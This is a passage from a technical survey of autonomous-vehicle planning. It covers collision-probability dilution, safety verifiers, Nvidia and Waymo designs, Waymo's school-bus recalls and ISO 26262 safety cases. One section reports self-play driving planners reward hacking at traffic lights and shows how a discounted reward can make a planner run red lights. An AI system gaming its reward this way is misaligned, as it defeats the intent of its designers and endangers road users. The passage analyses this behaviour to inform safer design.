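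An earlier version of the study, Toyota Research Institute's *On the Importance of Uncertainty Calibration in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2024), found only minor differences between the plans, although one model's predictions were clearly better. That version used open-loop tests, which put the car back on its recorded path at every step, so small differences could not build up.

### Probability dilution

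Suppose a planner expects an obstacle to be 3 metres to the side of the car's path, and the car will hit it if it is really within 1 metre. If the error is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of a collision is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-2}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-4}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The planner accepts the path if $P$ is below 1 per cent.

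| Standard deviation | Collision probability | 1% limit | Distance a 99% keep-out region requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.003% | Accept | 2.3 m (accept) |
| 2 m | 14% | Reject | 6.2 m (reject) |
| 20 m | 4% | Reject | 53 m (reject) |
| 100 m | 0.8% | Accept | 259 m (reject) |

The probability rises to about 16 per cent, when the standard deviation is about 3 metres, and then falls. It falls because, with very poor information, the obstacle could be almost anywhere, and only a small part of that area is in front of the car. Because of this effect, called probability dilution, a car with terrible sensors passes the test but could fail it with better ones.

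Balch, Martin and Ferson studied the problem in 2019 for satellite operators, who use noisy measurements to calculate whether two satellites will collide. *Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) reproduced it in a simplified simulation. Two satellites would collide if they came within 2 units of each other, and the true distance was 1.99, so they were on course to collide. The calculation started by treating every relative position as equally likely. As the measurements became noisier, it gave increasing confidence that the satellites would miss.

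Cunen and colleagues proposed instead to calculate how often two satellites exactly on the edge of a collision would produce a measured distance at least as large as the one observed. For a measured distance of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.5, the result is 22 per cent, while the ordinary probability of a collision is about 5 per cent. More noise makes a large measured distance more likely for such satellites, so the reported danger rises instead of falling. Critics dispute that this removes the problem in every case.

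*the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that there is no paradox. If we know nothing about two satellites, a low probability of collision is correct, because most pairs never collide. This is a good defence of the probability, but not of the 1 per cent limit. The probability can be low because the car has good evidence of a clear path or because it has hardly any evidence, and under the limit the car continues in both cases. In the second case, it should usually slow down and look again, as a contingency planner would if it expected to learn more.

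According to Cunen and colleagues, experienced satellite analysts use a high collision probability as a warning but do not treat a low one as a guarantee. Hejduk, Snow and Newman warn in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, written for NASA's collision-warning programme, that the probability can give a false sense of safety.

A standard deviation of 100 metres is unrealistic for a car's sensors, but dilution starts at much smaller values if the planner checks one moment at a time and a pedestrian's position is uncertain both along and across the road. Suppose a collision means coming within 1 metre of the pedestrian's position. Once the standard deviation exceeds about 7 metres in each direction, the chance of a collision at that moment is below 1 per cent everywhere on the road. A planner with a 1 per cent limit could then aim straight at the pedestrian's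 expected position. The 24-metre circles in Long and colleagues' test showed that forecasts can be that vague.

In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) calculate the probability of a collision by adding up the probability of every relative position in which two vehicles would overlap, and weight it by how severe the crash would be. They cover each vehicle with circles that extend slightly beyond its outline, so errors in the shape can only overstate the risk. But this does not prevent dilution, because any region of fixed size contains less of a distribution as the distribution spreads out.

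Such calculations may be poor warnings in practice. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to predict whether the plans of four end-to-end models would lead to a collision. On recorded drives, adding up the forecast probability over the car's outline had about half the average precision of checking whether the predicted boxes overlapped. Average precision is a measure of how often alarms are right. In simulation, the two methods did about equally well. Xiong and colleagues attribute the weak result to errors in the forecasts, not to dilution.

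### The price of a keep-out region

A keep-out region avoids dilution because it always grows with the uncertainty. In the last row of the table, the planner would have to stay 259 metres from the obstacle's expected position. It can't do that on a road, so it would stop, which is reasonable when it doesn't know where the obstacle is.

This approach makes the car more cautious than necessary when the uncertainty is moderate. Suppose the pedestrian's position has a standard deviation of 1 metre in each direction. A region based on 95 per cent coverage then has a radius of 3.45 metres, including the 1 metre within which a collision occurs. At its edge, the true probability of a collision is about 0.3 per cent rather than 5 per cent, because most of the positions outside the ellipse are far from the car. The car could come within about 2.3 metres before the risk reached 5 per cent.

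Shah and colleagues call their region the smallest that guarantees the chosen probability, but the example shows that a smaller region can also guarantee it. Outside their region, the chance of avoiding a collision is at least $p$ and may be much higher. The smaller region would be less cautious, but it would also have the dilution problem, shrinking and vanishing as the uncertainty grew.

Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments*, tried to reduce this excess caution. They point out that when a planner has an upper limit on risk, the real risk may still be far below it. Their robot runs several planners at once, each with a different limit, and estimates the actual risk of each plan so that it can choose one closer to the intended risk. This works only if the risk estimates are right,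 and diluted estimates would lead the robot to choose the boldest plan.

### Small risks over many steps

Shah and colleagues' guarantee applies to one vehicle at one time step. If each of ten regions has 95 per cent coverage and the errors are independent, the probability that the other vehicle leaves at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Leaving a region does not mean a collision, because the vehicle may go the other way.

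*Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) describes two common shortcuts for combining the risks from each step. One is to add them, which gives 50 per cent in this example, and the other is to multiply the chances of staying safe, as above. The true risk could be as low as 5 per cent if the same rare behaviour, such as an unexpected turn, takes the vehicle out of every region. Neither shortcut counts collisions between steps, and with steps of 0.8 seconds, a car at 12 m/s travels almost 10 metres between checks.

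Checking more often can also inflate the estimated risk. If a planner tested the same eight seconds at 100 points, each with 95 per cent coverage, multiplying the coverage probabilities would raise the calculated chance of leaving a region from 40 to 99.4 per cent, although the traffic had not changed. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) reports that adding the risks at each point makes planners extremely cautious, while multiplying the chances of staying safe is not guaranteed to overestimate the risk. Both methods may still rank paths in roughly the right order, which is enough to choose the safest path but not to meet a fixed risk limit.

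A more accurate method simulates many complete trajectories and counts the share that end in a collision. This method accounts for how each step depends on the one before, and it can check for collisions as finely as engineers want. But it takes far more computation. Measuring a risk of one in a million by plain counting would require many millions of simulated trajectories.

Engineers can instead make every region larger. If they add up the chances that a vehicle falls outside its region at each step, keeping the total for ten steps to 5 per cent requires 99.5 per cent coverage per step. This increases the radius of the ellipse from 2.45 to 3.26 standard deviations, or to 3.9 for ten vehicles over ten steps. The extra width is manageable, provided the errors are still Gaussian that far from the average.

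### Risk limits and real crashes

The limits in research papers look loose when compared with human driving. The robot planner in *Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) heavily penalises any action with a collision probability above 1 per cent. Drivers in the United States have roughly one police-reported crash for every half a million miles. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour that took a real 1 per cent risk once a minute would crash about every 50 miles, or 10,000 times as often as those drivers.

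Cars with such planners would not actually crash that often. Most plans stay well below the limit, the car makes a new plan long before it reaches the end of the old one, and other drivers also react. Much of the safety therefore comes from things the stated probability leaves out. In practice, a 1 per cent limit sets the width of the margin, and engineers have to find out from driving data how safe that margin is, as they would with a fixed following distance.

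### Objects with no probability

All of these methods start from a list of detected objects, so they cannot widen the margin around a pedestrian who was not detected. Shah and colleagues ran their tests on nuPlan, which supplies the list, so they could not measure the effect of missed pedestrians.

Missed objects are common enough to matter. Xiong and colleagues examined three-second plans from the four end-to-end models and counted a plan as a collision if it came within a metre of another road user. Each model had not detected the road user at all in between 10.6 and 20.7 per cent of its collisions. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, including the Uber crash in Tempe. In the other three, the vehicle's software failed to detect a truck, a crash barrier or a white trailer in its path.

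A detector's confidence score describes only the objects it has found. To interpret an image with no detections, the software needs the miss rate, which is the probability of no detection when an object is present. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that something is on the road ahead, and the detector reports nothing. If it misses 5 per cent of such objects, the chance falls to about 0.05 per cent. If it misses half of them, the chance falls only to about 0.5 per cent. *SAFARI* (2026), a paper on inspection robots, notes that its detector doesn't estimate the miss rate, so the robot can't directly treat a lack of detections as evidence that nothing is there. The miss rate also varies with the object's size, distance, lighting and contrast with the background.

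When a detector misses a car, checking the next image may not help much. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a stopped car ahead. The tracking software drops a detected car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. Fourteen misses in a row would have a probability of one in 100 trillion if the detector missed the car in 10 per cent of images at random. But misses are not always random, because a white trailer that blends into a bright sky in one image will probably do so in the next.

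One proposed remedy is to train a separate network to recognise dangerous plans. Xiong and colleagues built a monitor that reads the end-to-end model's internal data, which may contain traces of an object that the model never reported. One version ranked collisions with undetected objects about as well as other collisions, but it caught fewer of them at a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. In simulated emergencies, braking when the best version raised an alarm cut one model's collision rate from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent. A simple rule, braking when predicted boxes overlapped, cut it to 33.3 per cent.

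False alarms looked harmless in these tests because the run ended once the car braked to a stop. On recorded drives, the best monitor missed about half of the dangerous episodes when it raised one false alarm every two minutes. To catch 71 to 84 per cent of the episodes, it had to raise a false alarm every 30 seconds.

In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use the planner to decide which parts of an image to examine more closely. Their software first runs a detector on a low-resolution image. It then places imaginary objects at points on the road and tests whether the planner would brake harder for them. If so, the software examines that part of the image at higher resolution. It also checks the objects the car is already braking for, and repeats the process until no new area needs checking.

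This worked much better than relying on the detector's confidence. Of the relevant objects that the first pass missed and a full high-resolution pass could find, rechecking the least confident detections recovered 33 to 60 per cent, while using the imaginary objects to choose where to recheck recovered 85 to 97 per cent. The method used about a quarter of the pixels of the full pass. But the full pass itself found only 43 to 75 per cent of all the relevant objects that the first pass had missed.

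Bansal and colleagues add a simpler detector that does not use a neural network. It groups lidar points that rise above the ground and reports an obstacle without classifying it, because avoiding a collision does not require distinguishing a trailer from a barrier. If this detector finds an obstacle that the network missed and that the car could hit, the software brakes.

Because the method is geometric, engineers can calculate which objects it will always detect, given their height and distance, and set the car's speed limit accordingly. Suppose it always detects a 10-centimetre-high object within 30 metres. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay can then travel at up to 16 m/s (58 km/h) and still stop in time. The guarantee holds only under stated conditions. Bansal and colleagues tested the complete system in simulation, with detection failures they inserted themselves.

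## Which rules deployed systems keep, train in or drop

Most of the planners discussed so far were tested only in simulators or on recorded data. A company that puts cars on public roads also has to decide who or what will catch the planner's mistakes, and the choice depends on whether a human is supervising.

The industry describes supervision using levels of automation defined by SAE International, an engineering association. In a Level 2 car, the software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. A Level 4 car does all the driving within a limited area or set of conditions, and it has to handle its own failures because it can't rely on a person to take over.

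Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4 with nobody at the wheel. The Mercedes-Benz CLA, which uses Nvidia's driving software, is a Level 2 car, though Nvidia calls it "Level 2++", which is not an SAE level. It can follow a route through a city, but only while the driver supervises. Tesla also requires drivers to supervise the consumer version of its Full Self-Driving software.

Removing hand-written rules is a smaller step for Tesla than it would be for Waymo. When Tesla removed them in 2024, the driver could still brake if the network missed a red light. The Uber crash in Tempe showed that a human supervisor is not a reliable check, but a Level 4 car like Waymo's has no driver supervising it.

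### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo has moved towards fewer, larger models that learn from data what matters in a scene, instead of relying on what it calls "brittle human priors". An independent onboard layer still checks the models' trajectories, and Waymo calls this layer "non-negotiable" for expanding safely at Level 4.

The layer uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI to apply physical limits and traffic laws, so at least part of it is presumably learned.

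A fixed rule can still depend on learned software to apply it. To enforce a maximum braking rate, the layer only has to do some arithmetic on the planned speeds. To enforce a red light, it has to determine that the light is red and that it applies to the car's lane. If a network makes that judgement, the layer can fail to enforce the rule when the network is wrong.

The layer's independence also depends on which data it uses. If it relies on the objects that the driving model detects, it may miss any pedestrian the model has missed. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, which would allow a more independent check, but Waymo does not say in its account which data the layer uses.

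The account also doesn't list the limits, give the share of trajectories the layer rejects or explain what the car does after a rejection. Le Large and colleagues measured what their verifier added by running the same two planners with and without it. Waymo has more driving experience than any simulation study, with over 200 million driverless miles, but it offers no such comparison. Its judgement that the layer is necessary is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it.

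Waymo also applies rules outside the car. A separate AI system, the Critic, checks real and simulated trips for bad driving, from breaches of traffic law to uncomfortable braking. It reviews millions of road miles a week, so engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. Its findings can lead to a change in the next software release, but it cannot stop a car that is about to break a rule.

### Nvidia's two stacks

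Nvidia's software contains two complete driving systems, or stacks. One is an end-to-end model from the Alpamayo family, and the other is a classical stack with separate perception and planning. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that the company has both because nobody could know the end-to-end model was perfectly safe "until you drive it forever" (transcript in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*). The classical stack took Nvidia six or seven years to build, and engineers can fully trace how it reaches a decision.

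Both stacks run all the time, and a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between them. If the evaluator is confident that Alpamayo can handle the situation safely, Alpamayo drives. Otherwise, control returns to what Huang called a "simpler, safer guardrail system".

Neither Huang nor Nvidia's product page explains how the evaluator computes its confidence. The score could come from the spread of Alpamayo's sampled trajectories, from a detector of unfamiliar scenes, or from a risk calculation on the planned path, and each would miss different dangers. The threshold matters just as much, because if a detector raised as many false alarms as Redoubt, the classical stack would do much of the driving. Nvidia's public descriptions give no figure for how often the classical stack drives.

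Mammen and colleagues tested the calibration of the open research model, Alpamayo 1.5, so their results don't show how well calibrated the deployed model is. The technology writer Ksenia Se, who rode in a CLA in San Francisco with Ali Kani of Nvidia's automotive division, describes the open models as teachers, from which Nvidia trains smaller models that can run in a car. A smaller model could be better or worse calibrated than its teacher. Nvidia also states in a disclaimer that the open model is not a full driving stack and lacks redundant safety mechanisms.

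Kani illustrated the classical stack's role with a junction where a sign forbids right turns on red. The end-to-end model might find a gap in the traffic and plan the turn, but the classical stack enforces the sign and blocks it. The classical stack is acting as a verifier here, since a confidence switch would probably not trigger at such an ordinary junction. Nvidia therefore seems to use both designs, with explicit rules for known prohibitions and a switch for situations the model may not understand.

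Huang said every line of code in the system was safety-certified, but Nvidia's product page applies "safety-certified" only to the classical perception and planning stack. It describes the end-to-end stack as designed for complex situations. TechInformed's report on Huang's speech calls the classical stack "rules-based", though that stack also has to perceive the road, and Nvidia describes its wider safety framework as a mix of classical and AI-based models.

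On Se's ride, the car sometimes braked for no visible reason, hesitated or yielded too readily to other drivers. Kani thought the driver might have to take over during one lane change, but the car completed it on its own. Se does not report which stack caused the unnecessary braking, which would be hard to tell from the passenger seat.

The classical stack has a harder job at Level 4 because it can no longer hand control to the driver. If a strange scene makes the end-to-end model uncertain, the simpler classical stack must handle that scene safely. Nvidia's planned Level 4 hardware has two main computers, 14 cameras, nine radars and a lidar so that the car can continue if a component fails, but this redundancy does not make the classical stack any better at driving.

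| | Waymo robotaxi | Mercedes CLA with Nvidia software | Tesla Full Self-Driving, consumer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Supervision | Nobody in the car, but remote staff answer questions | Driver | Driver |
| Main planner | Large learned models | End-to-end model | Single network |
| Explicit rules in the car | A partly learned layer checks physical limits and traffic law | A classical stack blocks illegal moves and takes over when confidence is low | Tesla removed most of its hand-written driving code in version 12 |

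Mobileye published the RSS formulas in full, which allowed Koopman and colleagues to find and correct a flaw. Outsiders cannot do the same for Waymo's validation layer or Nvidia's evaluator, because the companies have described them in only a few sentences.

### Rules as rewards

Engineers can also use a rule as a reward or penalty during training and leave it out of the software that runs in the car. The planner then learns to drive in the way that gets the highest total reward.

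In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a planner entirely through self-play, in which it drove among copies of itself in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. The training used no human driving data. The planner covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

Its total reward at each moment is a weighted sum,

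$$R = \sum_i \alpha_i\, r_i$$

where each $r_i$ is one of the terms below and $\alpha_i$ is its weight:

| Term | What it does |
|---|---|
| Goal | Rewards reaching waypoints and the destination |
| Collision | Penalises hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, with an extra penalty at high speed |
| Off-road | Penalises leaving the road |
| Comfort | Penalises harsh or jerky acceleration |
| Lane | Rewards driving in the right direction, parallel to the lane and near its centre |
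| Velocity | Rewards forward progress |
| Reverse | Penalises reversing |
| Stop line | Penalises crossing a stop line at a red light |
| Time | Applies a small penalty at every step, except when the car is stationary |

Only a few of these terms resemble traffic laws, and none covers right of way or following distance. The planner learned to yield and merge because collisions lowered its score and blocked traffic kept it from reaching its goal.

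The reward weights vary from one simulated driver to the next, and the network receives each driver's weights as an input. Some drivers are cautious, others run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. Engineers can later change the weights without retraining the network. Lowering the weight on red lights makes the planner more likely to run them. The red-light rule remains only as an adjustable penalty that other rewards can outweigh.

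Red lights show how this can go wrong. Reinforcement learning normally discounts later rewards, so a planner prefers to reach its goal sooner. Suppose that what lies beyond the light is worth $V$ if the car goes now, each second of waiting multiplies that value by $\gamma$, and running the light carries a penalty $\alpha$. The planner gains by running the light if

$$V(1-\gamma^{T}) > \alpha$$

where $T$ is the remaining wait in seconds. With invented values of $V = 10$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, a wait of 10 seconds costs 0.96, so the planner stays. A wait of a minute costs 4.5, so it goes. The break-even point is about 16 seconds.

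Cusumano-Towner and colleagues dealt with this by limiting red lights in the simulator to 10 seconds, so that a planner heavily penalized for running them never benefited from doing so. They found that the trained planner also waited at the longer lights in benchmarks, which they attribute to its tendency to react to the present scene. The solution was sensible, but it means the planner stops at red lights partly because of a simulator detail unrelated to traffic law.

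Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a method similar to GIGAFLOW's to train planners on a detailed map of a real city, but the planners fell short of GIGAFLOW's results. The team traced the gap to specific failures, including reward hacking at traffic lights, where the planners found a way to collect reward that their designers had not intended. The planners also had no incentive to stop at stop signs. It is unclear whether GIGAFLOW's reward provides one, because the main text of its paper mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but the detailed definition of the stop-line term covers only red lights.

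### What GIGAFLOW's scores show

On the nuPlan benchmark with reactive traffic, GIGAFLOW scored 93.8, compared with 92.1 for the rule-based PDM-Closed and 94.2 for the hybrid Mosaic. In 1,118 scenarios each, GIGAFLOW had 15 collisions and Mosaic had 16 at-fault collisions. GIGAFLOW has no rule layer, yet it did about as well as two planners behind a verifier.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 15 collisions. They judged nine unavoidable, because the scenario started in an invalid state or noise in the data placed an object inside the car. In four, a recorded pedestrian walked into the car while it was stopped or trying to get away. Other vehicles caused the last two by running red lights. If this analysis is right, a verifier could have prevented almost none of these collisions.

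This is good evidence that a car can avoid collisions without hand-written rules on board, but it doesn't show whether the car would obey red lights, because nuPlan's score doesn't count them. Running a red light can even raise the score, since the benchmark rewards progress and penalises hard braking. The CARLA benchmark, where GIGAFLOW also beat the previous best, is more informative about red lights because it penalises running one almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle.

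GIGAFLOW's training also handles uncertainty in an unusual way, by making the simulator hard to predict. The planner does not calculate the probability that a particular car will turn. It cannot observe other drivers' goals, and it sees only the 20 nearest road users. Up to 5 per cent of the other drivers are sometimes blind to the traffic around them, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random. A planner that relies too much on others driving predictably collides and loses points, so it learns to leave room. This safety margin is in the network's weights, where an engineer can't read it or set it to 99 per cent.

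All of this happened in simulation, where the planner received the positions of other road users. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that such a planner must be transferred to a real car before anyone makes claims about its performance there. Real drivers also differ from copies of the planner. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on the road, because a planner that only maximises its reward may be unpredictable to the people around it. The paper's method adds a reward for driving that is likely under a model of human traffic.

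Planners that learn by imitation have no reward through which to absorb rules, so engineers can filter the training data instead. Kani told Se that Nvidia trains on good driving and removes bad demonstrations. If the filter deletes every recording in which a driver rolls through a stop sign, the network trains only on drivers who stop. But whoever writes the filter has to define a proper stop, so engineers still write the rule by hand and apply it to the training data. Removing the bad examples also doesn't teach the network that rolling through is forbidden, and in a situation where the data contains few stops of any kind, the network has little to copy.

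### The school-bus recall

Waymo's troubles with school buses are a useful test of these designs because the law is simple and the public record is unusually detailed. In Texas, a driver who approaches a stopped school bus showing its stop signals must stop and stay stopped, even if no child is in sight.

Wessling (2025), in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*, reports that a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car illegally passing a stopped school bus in September 2025. Nobody was in the car to supervise it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation the following month. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

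Waymo gave its explanation in December, in a filing that the regulator published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had not overlooked the buses. They had stopped, or were stopping, and then drove on too early. It happened like this:

1. The car yields to a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm.
2. The software predicts what the bus and other road users intend to do.
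3. From this, it concludes that the car may be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. A feature designed to keep the car from obstructing such vehicles makes it move on, although the stop arm is still out.

The feature existed before the problem, which began with a software release of 20 August 2025 that most of the fleet received in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking a bus that was actually waiting for children.

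The first known case occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then continued. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October, the company decided to send out a correction before its next regular release, and by 17 November all affected cars had it. Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. But Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, states that Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

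After the correction, the software puts staying stopped for a school bus ahead of getting out of another vehicle's way. Rulebooks make this kind of ranking explicit. It is unclear from Waymo's filing whether engineers wrote the new priority as a rule or trained it into a model.

### A rule, a network or a sensor?

The new prediction method triggered the behaviour that led to the recall. Perception was not the main fault, since the cars had responded to the buses before moving off. Prediction in modern systems is usually learned, though the filing does not specify whether this method was. A wrong prediction caused a violation only because the software allowed the car to act on it.

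Better calibration would not have been enough. Even if the software had correctly estimated an 80 per cent chance that the car was blocking the bus, the car would still have had to stay where it was, because the law makes no exception for a driver who is in the way. A planner that minimises expected cost would obey only if its penalty for passing a school bus were larger than anything it could gain by moving. Someone has to add that penalty. GIGAFLOW's rewards, for example, would not produce it, because they penalise passing a stopped bus only if the car hits someone.

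If the validation layer was running on the recalled cars and checked every trajectory against traffic laws, it should have rejected the trajectories that took them past school buses' extended stop arms. It may have lacked a rule for school buses, applied the rule only to the initial stop, or accepted the same reason for moving as the planner did. Waymo's filing doesn't mention the layer.

### After the correction

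On the morning of 12 January 2026, about two months after the correction, an empty Waymo car in Austin came upon a school bus picking up students on the other side of the road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

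Asking a human is a fallback for an uncertain system, and here the fallback was the part that failed. The software appears to have treated the answer as settled. A planner that kept track of probabilities could have weighed it against its own observations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car was 90 per cent sure the signals were active and that remote agents are wrong 2 per cent of the time. After hearing "No", the probability that the signals were active would be

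$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.16$$

A 16 per cent chance of driving past children boarding a bus is far too high, so the car should have kept waiting or asked again. Uncertainty-aware planning could have helped, as could a hand-written rule forbidding the car to pass while its own sensors still detected an extended stop arm.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Unfiltered recordings of that street would have given a network one example of a road user stopping and five of road users driving on. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the law applies no matter how often people break it.

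In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. According to Claims Journal, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo reported that the correction was complete. That doesn't prove the correction failed, because the period after it was also much longer. Suppose the count covers two school months before the correction and eight after it, with the same amount of driving each month. If the correction had halved the monthly number of incidents, two-thirds of the total would still have come afterwards. If it had cut the number by 90 per cent, only 29 per cent would have. On these assumptions, the correction may have helped, but it didn't come close to solving the problem.

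Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes, from the regulator's document, that the actual totals are confidential. It also quotes Waymo's reply that the company has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. Citations are an incomplete measure of incidents, since the first known incident in 2025 did not lead to one. The inquiry has not yet established what caused the later incidents, and the one on 12 January shows that their causes may differ from those of the earlier ones.

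NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers another Waymo recall, which concerned flooded lanes on faster roads. A car might detect water too deep to cross and slow down without stopping. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers Waymo cars that entered freeway construction zones at speed. Waymo attributed this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

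| Case | Did the software detect the hazard? | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Yes | Getting out of the way took priority over staying stopped |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | It stopped, but asked whether the signals were active | A remote agent gave the wrong answer and the car acted on it |
| Flooded lanes | Yes | The car might slow down when it should have stopped |
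| Construction zones | Perhaps not always | The car gave other hazards priority, did not recognise the zone, or both |

In at least two of the four cases, the car had detected the hazard and still did the wrong thing, so better perception would not have prevented those errors. Conflicting priorities are also hard to find by testing one behaviour at a time. A car should stay put for a school bus, but it should also usually make way for one. The conflict appeared only when a change to a different part of the software made both priorities apply at once. A system with 50 such priorities has 1,225 pairs that could conflict, and an update to the prediction software could expose a conflict in any of them.

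## Assurance arguments for keeping or removing the rules

A company can't test every pair of priorities in every kind of traffic, so before it runs cars without drivers, it has to argue that the testing it did is enough. It does this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's review of new international rules, divides a safety case into claims, arguments and supporting evidence. A rule layer changes which claims the company has to make and what evidence can support them.

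### What a rule layer does for the argument

Take the claim that a robotaxi will not run into a stopped vehicle. With a rule layer, engineers can split it into four smaller claims:

1. The verifier rejects every trajectory that leaves too little room to stop.
2. The verifier receives the stopped vehicle's position, accurate to within a stated error.
3. After a rejection, the fallback stops the car in the room that remains.
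4. The road has at least as much grip as the calculation assumes.

One argument for keeping the rules is that engineers can check them more thoroughly than a learned planner. A following-distance check takes two speeds and a gap as inputs. With 200 possible values for each speed and 1,000 for the gap, a computer can quickly test all 40 million combinations. Engineers can also read the whole program and prove that it does what they intended. The planner's input includes camera images with millions of pixels, so engineers can only sample its behaviour.

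Proving the first claim does not establish the other three, which need measurements of perception, tests on a track and limits on the weather the car may drive in. Koopman and colleagues raised a similar objection, that fixed "worst" values hide a probability.

Without a rule layer, the company has to claim that the planner itself avoids stopped vehicles in every situation the car will encounter. Nearly all the evidence for that claim is statistical and applies to one version of the network, so engineers have to collect much of the evidence again after retraining. With a rule layer, retraining the network does not change the verifier's code, and the verifier's tests remain valid.

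That advantage depends on where the verifier gets its inputs. Mosaic's verifier uses a constant-velocity forecast, which does not change when engineers retrain a planner. If a verifier uses a learned predictor, its forecasts change each time engineers retrain the predictor. A change in prediction led to Waymo's school-bus recall.

### Dividing a requirement under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the main international standard on faults in vehicle electronics, has a formal procedure for dividing the work between a planner and a verifier. Engineers first rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily a driver could control it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A, the least demanding, to D. Hazards rated below A need only ordinary quality management. A driverless car has nobody to take control, so many of its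 hazards are rated closer to D.

Level D requires a degree of specification and review that engineers can't readily apply to a large neural network. But the standard lets them divide a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent elements. They can develop one to level C and the other to level A, or both to level B. They can also develop the verifier to level D, in which case the learned planner needs only ordinary quality management.

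Each element has to satisfy the original requirement by itself. The verifier, the sensors it reads and the fallback it triggers must therefore prevent the collision whatever the planner proposes. Engineers also have to show that no single fault can defeat both elements, so they have to check for a shared power supply, computer, map or list of detected objects. If the verifier uses a list produced by a neural network, that network needs level D evidence too, which moves the hard problem from planning to perception. This is one reason a geometric lidar detector like the one Bansal and colleagues built is attractive.

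The letters describe how carefully engineers must develop each part. They are not failure rates, so engineers cannot multiply two of them to get the risk of a crash.

ISO 26262 also covers only malfunctions. A network that runs exactly as its engineers trained it, but mistakes a white trailer for bright sky, has not malfunctioned. In *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020) similarly argue that traditional validation can miss dangers nobody has listed, because its test cases come from requirements and known dangerous situations.

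### When the planner and the verifier share a blind spot

Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 10,000 miles, and a verifier misses one dangerous trajectory in 1,000. If the two kinds of error are independent, a dangerous trajectory gets through at a rate of

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

per mile, or once in 10 million miles.

Now suppose that both use the same list of detected objects, and that in 5 per cent of the dangerous cases the list omits the object the car is about to hit. The verifier can't catch any of these. If $c$ is the share of cases in which both are blind and $m$ is the verifier's miss rate in the rest, the share that gets through is

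$$c + (1-c)\,m = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.001 \approx 0.051$$

The car then follows a dangerous trajectory about once in 196,000 miles, 51 times as often as the first calculation suggested.

| Dangerous cases in which both are blind | Miles per failure, verifier misses 1 in 1,000 of the rest | Miles per failure, verifier misses none of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | No failures |
| 0.1% | 5 million | 10 million |
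| 1% | 910,000 | 1 million |
| 5% | 196,000 | 200,000 |
| 20% | 49,800 | 50,000 |

Once the shared blind spot reaches a few per cent, improving the verifier's rules has almost no benefit, and adding a second way of detecting objects would help far more.

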